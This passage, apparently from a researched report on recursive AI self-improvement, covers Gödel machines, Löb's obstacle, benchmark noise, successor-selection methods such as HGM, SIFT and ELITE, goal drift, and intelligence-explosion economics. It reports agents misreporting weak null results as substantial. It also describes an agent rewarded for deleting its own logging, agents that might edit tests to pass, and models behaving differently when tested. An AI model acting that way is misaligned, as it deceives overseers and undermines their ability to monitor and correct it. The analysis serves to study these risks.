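This limit applies to one part at a time. A model that can speed up one kernel can probably speed up others, and the gains add up as it works through the rest of the code. The parts that nobody has sped up then take up a growing share of the remaining time. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

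### Research without a score to raise

In all these cases, people supplied a number for the system to improve. Much of AI research consists of deciding what to measure and whether the measurements answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether agents can do this work, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

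They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for processors and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they judged evidence poorly. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial result, even though tests that small could easily have missed a real effect.

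Both agents also gave up too early. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with time left and more than half of the model credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

The agents failed even though they had been told what was wrong. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Human graders later made many of the same criticisms. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running the better experiments they needed. Written criticism leaves the researcher to decide whether to fix a problem by revising the text or by running a new study. The agents in A-Evolve-Training did change course, but a leaderboard had shown them that their approach was not working, and they had been instructed to believe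 it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the rejections. A weak scaffold doesn't seem to explain them either, because when the team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures. Both models predate autumn 2026, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.

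There is some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the investigation ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion over the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. The human choice was easy to beat in these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

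Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress even if models never acquire good research judgement. Big new ideas arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kernel optimisation fits this description, as does most of A-Evolve-Training. But somebody still has to choose a measure worth improving, and Nemotron's training would have gone wrong in the third round if the internal score had been the only measure.

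### Chips, the slowest loop

Chip design, like kernels, suits AI systems because software can check whether a redesigned circuit still behaves correctly and estimate its size, speed and power use. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a post from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its models' suggestions reduced circuit area in two units of Jalapeño, its first chip, by about 13 and 10 per cent. The models also improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent when working on a graphics processor from the chip company AMD. As Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* notes, these gains apply to individual blocks of circuitry, not to the whole chip, so Amdahl's law limits their effect too.

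The results take a long time to reach any working AI system. OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on Jalapeño in early 2025. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI had started testing the chip and planned to use it for customers' queries later that year. By November, OpenAI was testing the chip-design skills of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model several generations newer than o3-mini. Jalapeño is designed to run finished models, not to train new ones, so it can help to build a successor only indirectly, for example by running the agents that write the training code.

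OpenAI describes the AMD gains as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. That refers to the design work. AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacturing, and faster design does not shorten that step.

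## How a system can tell that a change to itself is an improvement

When the two scores in A-Evolve-Training disagreed, people had already told the agents which one to rely on. A system that improves itself without such help needs its own way to distinguish a real improvement from an apparent one. Mistakes also do more harm in such a system, because the changed version makes the next change. A proof could show that a change is an improvement, but one is rarely available. Tests are practical, but they are noisy and can measure the wrong thing.

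### The Gödel machine

The classic design based on proof comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the environment, using any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the program itself. The programmers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the starting program and a utility function *u*, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof, until it has proved that

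*u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(leave the program as it is and keep searching).

It then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The condition is strict because its right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A rewrite that is better than the current program can therefore still fail the condition if waiting is worth more. So as long as the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes is the best choice open to it by its own utility function. The axioms must also be true for the rewrite to help in the real world.

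The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment needed to make the change, whatever the exact benefit.

Most useful changes are much harder to prove beneficial, and the first difficulty is finding the proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. With 64 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets a share of one in 64²⁰, or about one in 10³⁶. Even if that program needed only one step, a computer that runs 10¹⁸ steps a second could take about 42 billion years to reach it. The delay doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, which makes the method theoretically optimal, but Yampolskiy notes that this kind of search is infeasible in practice. Schmidhuber left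 open which theorems the programmers should supply at the start to shorten the search.

Writing the axioms is a more basic problem. To prove that a new file viewer will help a coding agent, we would need axioms about how a language model with billions of weights responds to the viewer and about which bugs the agent will encounter. These axioms can be probabilistic, but someone still has to specify the probabilities.

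The machine also has to ignore some real improvements because they have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't prove that these changes are improvements either. That is correct, but engineers rarely wait for a proof before trying a change to see whether it works.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

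An agent that relies on proof has another problem when it considers a successor as capable as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same. They called this tiling because it creates a repeating pattern.

Suppose an agent acts only if its formal system, *T*, proves that the action achieves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. The successor will know more or think faster, so the agent can't list its future actions and check them one by one. It has to show in general that whenever *T* proves an action will achieve the goal, the action really will. For each such claim *X*, *T* would have to prove

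Prov(*X*) → *X*,

which means "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true".

Löb's theorem makes this impossible in general. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if a system of this kind proves Prov(*X*) → *X*, then it also proves *X*. So *T* can prove that its own proofs of *X* are reliable only if it can prove *X*. If it could do this for every claim about an action, it would prove that every action achieves the goal, including doing nothing.

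In the simplest case, *X* is "0 = 1". Then Prov(*X*) → *X* means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, that is, that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent *T* therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. An agent with system *T*₃ could build one with *T*₂, which could build one with *T*₁. But each generation can prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of what a self-improving agent needs, and the last one can't approve any successor.

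Schmidhuber argues that when a Gödel machine proves a rewrite useful, the proof already accounts for all the later rewrites that this one leads to. Löb's theorem suggests that such proofs would be hard to find for ambitious changes. To justify a new proof searcher, the machine may have to show that whatever the new searcher proves useful really is useful. The optimality theorem would still hold if the machine never made a rewrite, because it guarantees only that any rewrite the machine does make is the best one.

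### Partial repairs

The simplest fix is to restrict what the agent may rewrite, an option Weaver (2013) mentions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. If the reasoning system is off limits, much as Eurisko's protected core was, the agent never has to approve a new one, but it also can't improve the one it has.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid the steady loss of strength. Weaver calls these constructions clever but nonstandard, and instead adds to arithmetic the idea that a statement can be assertible, which is weaker than being true. The system can affirm that its own theorems are assertible, but it can't always go from "assertible" to "true", so Löb's theorem doesn't cause the same problem. An agent can then approve a successor because the successor's success is assertible, though this is a weaker guarantee.

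Another approach changes the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three assumptions about knowledge or belief, together with sentences that refer to themselves:

- If an agent knows that *A* implies *B*, and knows *A*, then it knows *B*.
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- It knows everything that the logic proves.

Each of these sounds harmless, and most standard models of rational agents include all three. But those models become inconsistent once the agent can reason about sentences that refer to its own knowledge. The paper offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency, so each must weaken at least one part of this combination.

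The fix closest to real AI systems is to stop requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

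Löb's theorem is therefore a serious problem for a system that has to prove everything, but a much smaller one for a system that accepts a successor because it is very probably sound. No self-improving system of the 2020s described so far chooses its changes by proof. But a system that accepts high probability instead of proof still needs evidence, which in practice comes mostly from tests.

### What a test score can establish

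Suppose an agent solves half of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. If it solves a fraction *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. Now suppose the system tries 20 changes, none of which makes any difference. The highest of 20 random results is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so the best variant will look about 4 points better by luck. A system that simply keeps the top scorer will record an improvement when it has made none.

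More tasks reduce the noise, but slowly. To detect a true gain *d* between two versions on independent sets of tasks, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

tasks. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

| True gain, starting from 50% | Tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 390 |
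| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,000 |

Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of tasks needed to confirm it. A system's early, large improvements are therefore cheap to confirm, but later ones are smaller and cost more. Confirming a two-point gain takes 9,800 tasks, more than most coding benchmarks have. Fu and colleagues paid about $6 to test an agent on 50 tasks, and at that price, testing both the old and new versions on 9,800 tasks would cost about $2,350.

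Testing the old and new versions on the same tasks makes a small gain easier to detect, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. If 6 per cent of tasks are solved only by the new version and 4 per cent only by the old one, about 1,950 tasks are enough to detect the gain of two percentage points. Running each task several times also reduces the noise, but it doesn't show whether the gain extends to other tasks.

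When good changes are rare, a large share of the changes that pass even a strict test can be useless. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed changes add two points and the rest do nothing. A test with the properties above would accept four of the five good changes and two or three of the 95 useless ones, since 2.5 per cent of the useless ones would look significantly better by chance. More than a third of the accepted changes would then be useless. Hidden test data doesn't remove this problem if the system keeps reusing it, which is why Srikanth and colleagues also needed separate benchmarks.

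Fu and colleagues give a clear example of an agent that won a search by luck. They ran the search on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the top scorer solved 19. They then tested both agents three times on the full set of 89 tasks, where the starting agent averaged 29.2 per cent and the top scorer 28.1 per cent. The top scorer's lead in the search was 10 percentage points, but with 50 tasks and about 20 candidates, luck alone could produce a lead of up to about 12.

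Some defects don't affect the score at all. A change might introduce a security hole, for example, or fail only on a kind of input that the benchmark doesn't contain. If each accepted change has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden defect, the chance of at least one after 50 changes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If extra checks caught nine in ten of these defects, the chance of having at least one would fall to about 10 per cent, but it would be back at 63 per cent after 500 changes. A careful system can delay its first hidden defect, but it will probably acquire one eventually if it keeps changing itself. It therefore needs to find and undo old changes as well as screen new ones.

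### Judging an agent by its descendants

Even an exact score could be the wrong measure, because a self-improving system needs agents that produce good successors, and these may not be the agents that score best themselves. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on the assumption that agents that score well also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that this connection is weak.

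One study examined the family trees of agents produced by three self-improving systems, and compared each system's rating of an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. The DGM and an earlier system, SICA, both rate an agent by its own benchmark score. For these two systems, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across two benchmarks, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 7 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

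The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead rates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the clade has passed by the number it has taken. Suppose agents A and B have two children each, and every agent takes 60 tests. A passes 30 and its children pass 27 each, while B passes 24 and its children pass 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, 50 per cent to 40, but A's clade has passed 84 of 180 tests, or 47 per cent, and B's has passed 93, or 52 per cent. The HGM would therefore be more likely to build on B.

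This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score. To avoid a circular comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated an agent's rating. Both correlations are weighted toward agents whose ratings are based on more tests. Without the weighting, the measure's advantage almost disappeared on SWE-bench (0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA) but grew on Polyglot.

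Noise probably explains part of the weak correlation between an agent's own score and its potential. On 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6 points. If the agents in a tree differ in true ability by about the same amount, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.7. The clade rating draws on more tests, so it would predict better even if every agent's ability matched its potential. The cause of the weak correlation may not matter to a system choosing which agent to build on, since the score is a poor guide either way. But the figures don't show how often an agent with lower true ability is the better ancestor.

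The HGM also allocates tests differently from the DGM, which gives every working agent a fixed set of tasks. After each test, the HGM either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one. Its rule allows about 55 agents for 800 tests, an average of fewer than 15 tests each, and promising agents get more. At the end, it picks an agent whose success rate is high even on a pessimistic estimate, so an agent that has passed all four of its tests would lose to one that has passed 40 out of 50.

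With 800 tests each, the HGM solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the HGM using 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score of the HGM's agent rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, it beat the starting agent by 5.3 points, or 11 tasks, and a well-known human-designed agent by one task.

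Wang and colleagues also connect their measure to Schmidhuber's ideal by proving that a system with perfect knowledge of how good each agent's clade will become could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. However, the theorem assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that the system can repeat its tests without consequences, and that only the final agent matters. Schmidhuber's machine has only one lifetime, and searching for proofs uses up part of it. The theorem shows that the quality of an agent's descendants is the right thing to estimate, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

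The idea of judging a change by its long-term effects is older than the HGM. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his co-workers used a "success-story algorithm", which periodically undid any self-modifications that had not led to a higher rate of reward. A system can use this method to remove bad changes that it has already accepted.

A more direct way to find out whether an improver has become better is to give the earlier and later versions identical starting material and compare their results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes this as a "same-start comparison". The Self-Taught Optimizer experiments and Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test both took this form. Such comparisons take a lot of compute because each data point requires an entire improvement run.

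### Replacing tests with a model's judgement

A capable model can often recognise a bad change by reading it, as an experienced programmer can. Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, uses this to decide which agents to build on before the slow tests finish. A judge model reads the complete code of two agents and picks the better one. It never sees the benchmark tasks or the results. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones, then fits a strength *θ* to every agent so that

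probability that the judge picks *i* over *j* = *θᵢ*/(*θᵢ* + *θⱼ*).

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, combines scattered and sometimes contradictory judgements into one ranking. An agent with strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons with an agent of strength 1. SIFT then picks parents based on their rank and test results, and is less likely to pick agents it has already picked often.

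Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 tasks costs $6. SIFT reached 35.1 per cent on Polyglot within 30 steps, whereas the DGM, using the same coding model, reached 30.7 per cent after 80. Three more runs of SIFT ended between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8 per cent, so the judge seems to have helped, though that was only one run.

On TerminalBench, the agent the judge chose had solved 18 of the 50 search tasks, and the top scorer had solved 19. In the repeated full tests, the judge's choice averaged 36.7 per cent and the top scorer averaged 28.1 per cent. The judge had flagged that the top scorer's main new feature, a step that verified its own answers, was off by default and would probably do nothing. The search score didn't reflect this because the agent had done well by luck without the feature.

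The result depends on a good judge. A weaker model ranked the agents almost as well overall, but it ordered pairs within its own top five correctly only half the time, no better than chance. In the best runs, the judge was a stronger model than the one doing the coding. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't purely self-judged improvement, since the system relied on a better judge than it could have supplied itself.

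A system can improve its own evaluator, but the evaluator's standards may then change along with the agents. Unless something is held fixed, a rising score might only reflect more lenient scoring. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a search that uses HGM's clade measure and freezes the evaluator while it scores an agent.

### Inheritance without task tests

Ren and colleagues went further with ELITE, which uses no task results while it improves an agent. In each round, a model proposes seven improvements, and the system applies each one to a separate copy of the same parent agent. Simple automatic checks reject any version that doesn't run or lacks a required part. The model then reads the remaining versions, decides which of their features are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. In one round, it combined a version that could read the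 whole output of a command with one that reported whether the command had failed.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs for each system. All three systems began with the same agent and model. The DGM and HGM used the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
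|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks used in their searches and almost nothing on the others, so the DGM's 86.7 per cent is much weaker evidence of general improvement. But overfitting can't fully explain the high scores on SWE-bench Pro, because ELITE gained nearly as much there without receiving any results. The starting agent may have had weaknesses that mattered especially on those tasks.

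ELITE also cost less and took less time, at about $8 and 5 hours a run, compared with $45 and 43 hours for the DGM. With a second model, it again did slightly worse than the others on SWE-bench Pro and better on Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified, although the DGM and HGM had only one run each with that model.

Without the simple checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7. But the checks can't show whether a working agent is better than the previous one. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, two of the five accepted updates had made the agent worse, although it improved overall from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent. ELITE could not detect either setback. The researchers only know that the method works because they tested the agents later, so it still depends on tests run outside the loop.

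Code is also easier to read than weights. A model can read two functions and identify the one that reports errors, but it can't identify the better of two trained networks by inspecting their billions of weights. This kind of judgement and inheritance suits changes to a scaffold, but a system that retrains its own base model will still need many tests.

### Whether the successor has the same goal

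All these methods test whether a successor is more capable, but not whether it uses its abilities for the same purpose. The Gödel machine tests both at once, because it measures every rewrite by its current utility function. It can replace even that function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one, so it would reject a new function that gave large rewards for nothing.

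This preserves whatever goal the programmers wrote down, including any mistake in it. Schmidhuber mentions environments where repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward. A Gödel machine there might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, and this would count as an improvement under the goal it was given.

Tiling agents were also meant to preserve goals. In LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent in a logical system would rely on proof to trust that the agents it creates will keep goals similar to its own. A trained model has no written utility function for a proof to refer to, so its developers have to infer its goals from its behavior, and a capability test is a poor basis for this.

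When fixing a bug is the only way to pass the tests, a coding agent that tries to fix the bug behaves the same as one that tries to make the tests pass. The two differ when an agent can edit the tests or write code that works only for the cases tested. A benchmark without such opportunities will give both agents the same score, whether it has 500 tasks or 9,800, because adding more tasks of the same kind only reduces noise. If a benchmark has such opportunities and its scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, the agent that tries to make the tests pass scores higher, as happened when the DGM rewarded an agent for deleting its own logging.

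A developer can test for bad behaviour directly, but rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out. If an agent behaves well in all of 500 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 6,000 incidents. This limit holds only if the agent behaves the same way in trials as in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

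An agent's values can also affect what it builds. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares coding agents that were given different values. When asked to find a formula to fit data, agents given "openness" wrote programs of about 2,000 lines, compared with 890 for "conservation" and about 1,050 for agents with no assigned value. The number of evaluations and the cost were similar. Longer programs tended to score better, so selecting for high scores might unintentionally favour some values over others.

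Small shifts in an agent's goals can add up over generations. Suppose each agent would make the same choice as its parent in 99 per cent of cases that involve its goals. Each generation would look much like the one before, but after 50 generations agreement with the original could fall to about 60 per cent if the shifts never cancelled out. Comparing each new agent with the original as well as with its parent would reveal this drift, but only if the comparison includes cases where the goals lead to different choices. Someone has to think of those cases in advance, and a more capable successor will have options that the original never had.

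## When each improvement speeds up the next

A system that accepted only real improvements could still run out of them. How far it gets depends on how much more improvement each gain makes possible.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced the problem with the first nuclear reactor. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For self-improvement, we can let *k* be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, one unit from outside leads to a total of

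1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

The total is 2 units at *k* = 0.5, 10 units at 0.9 and 100 units at 0.99. When *k* is 1 or above, the total has no limit.

On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off. After the last pull, *k* was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as on *k*.

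Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If *k* is well below 1, the easy discoveries run out and even millions of brilliant AI researchers achieve little more than one. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If it is well above 1 and the gains arrive quickly, for example through better software, one system could improve enormously before anyone built a new chip factory.

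He favoured the third possibility, partly because human intelligence evolved without needing exponentially more time for each advance. But he did not offer the reactor as evidence. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate when the pile would become self-sustaining, and nobody can make the equivalent calculation for AI. An AI pursuing a goal may also look for ways around an obstacle, which uranium cannot do with a control rod.

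The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), separated two quantities that *k* combines:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows by the same percentage each year. That percentage shrinks as recalcitrance rises and grows as it falls. These terms are useful for organising the argument, but there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence.

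### The economists' condition

Economists avoid part of this problem by measuring the efficiency of software instead of its intelligence. Let *A* be the software level, defined so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Their model, adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation in general, is

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

- *L* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, whether human or AI.
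- *λ* (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At *λ* = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for the researchers' basic productivity.

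Now suppose AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed stock of computing power, *C*. The research input is then *L* = *C* × *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Substituting this gives

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Progress accelerates if the feedback parameter *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds 1, because the growth rate then rises as *A* rises. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is less than 1, progress slows down. More chips make progress faster at any given software level, but they don't change *r*.

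We can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research. When the number of human researchers grows steadily, *A* in the model eventually grows *r* times as fast as the number of researchers. So *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If researchers increase by 20 per cent a year and software efficiency by about 30 per cent, *r* is roughly 1.5.

### Two futures that start alike

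Take *λ* = 1 and suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 1.2 | Months if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 24.0 |
| Sixth | 6.7 | 28.5 |

With *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about nine years and two months in total. The model predicts infinite efficiency at that point, so it must stop being accurate before then. With *r* = 0.8, software efficiency doubles fewer than six times in the same period.

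After two years, though, software would be about 4.4 times as efficient in one case and 3.6 times in the other. Measurements of software progress are much too imprecise to tell the two cases apart reliably. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval contains the second doubling time in one column and nearly reaches it in the other.

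An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case where *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Estimates of r

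Estimating *r* requires data on how fast a field's algorithms improved and how fast its research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected the following central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
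| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant field in the table. Its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could fizzle even there. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a median improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of *r* for two reasons. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from scaffolds and faster running, which they thought might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for *r* was about 1 to 4. Much of this range therefore rests on judgement, and the measure of research effort behind it is also uncertain because counting researchers ignores changes in their ability.

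An *r* above 1 would not be unusual for a technology. Davidson had earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics processors. But *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because it must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie just above the level of the first AI that can replace human researchers, since people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible. Still, *r* could fall below 1 long before software reached a physical limit.

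### How far labour can replace computing power

The historical estimates all come from periods when researchers had more computing power each year. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, which puts the threshold well inside the range.

The simplest way to include computing power is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs. Let *L* be research labour, *E* the computing power for experiments and *R* the resulting research output:

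*R* = *L*^*s* × *E*^(1 − *s*).

The exponent *s* measures how much labour matters. If labour and computing matter equally, *s* = 1/2, and doubling both inputs doubles output. With fixed computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour, because the square root of 4 is 2. At *s* = 1/3, it takes eight times the labour. The speed-up in research therefore differs from labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

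A laboratory's budget gives a rough indication of *s*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a laboratory that spends efficiently should spend a share *s* of its research budget on labour. If an extra dollar achieved more when spent on researchers than on chips, the laboratory would hire more researchers until the difference disappeared. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the share is roughly the same for research budgets, doubling output would require eight times the labour.

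This also changes the threshold for acceleration. If better software gives the laboratory more AI researchers but no more experiments, research output grows only as *A*^*s*, and *r* has to exceed 1/*s*. With *s* = 1/2, the threshold is 2 instead of 1. But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling *A* halved the compute needed for every useful experiment, the laboratory could run twice as many on the same chips, and the threshold would return to 1. The actual threshold is probably between these two values, because some of the saved compute is likely to go into larger experiments.

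#### When more labour stops helping

Cobb–Douglas may itself overstate how much extra labour helps. It implies that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, so 10,000 times the labour would give 100 times the output on the same computing power. It seems unlikely that this many researchers could keep learning so much more from the same experiments.

Suppose instead that output is *R* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), with labour, computing and output all starting at 1. The two inputs still matter equally at the start, but each is harder to replace with the other.

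| Labour, with computing fixed | Output under Cobb–Douglas | Output if computing is harder to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

Under the second formula, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the pace of research. Small changes in labour would hardly reveal this limit, because both formulas predict nearly the same output when labour rises by 10 or 20 per cent.

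There are two reasons to take this possibility seriously. Laboratories already depend heavily on experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Past algorithmic progress has also helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm might not help at all until the laboratory had enough chips to take advantage of it.

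Eth and Davidson reply that researchers with plenty of labour and few chips would design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running anything and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. They could also rely more on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed so many algorithms that work only at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

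These are plausible ways to save computing power, but it is unclear how much they would save. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips.

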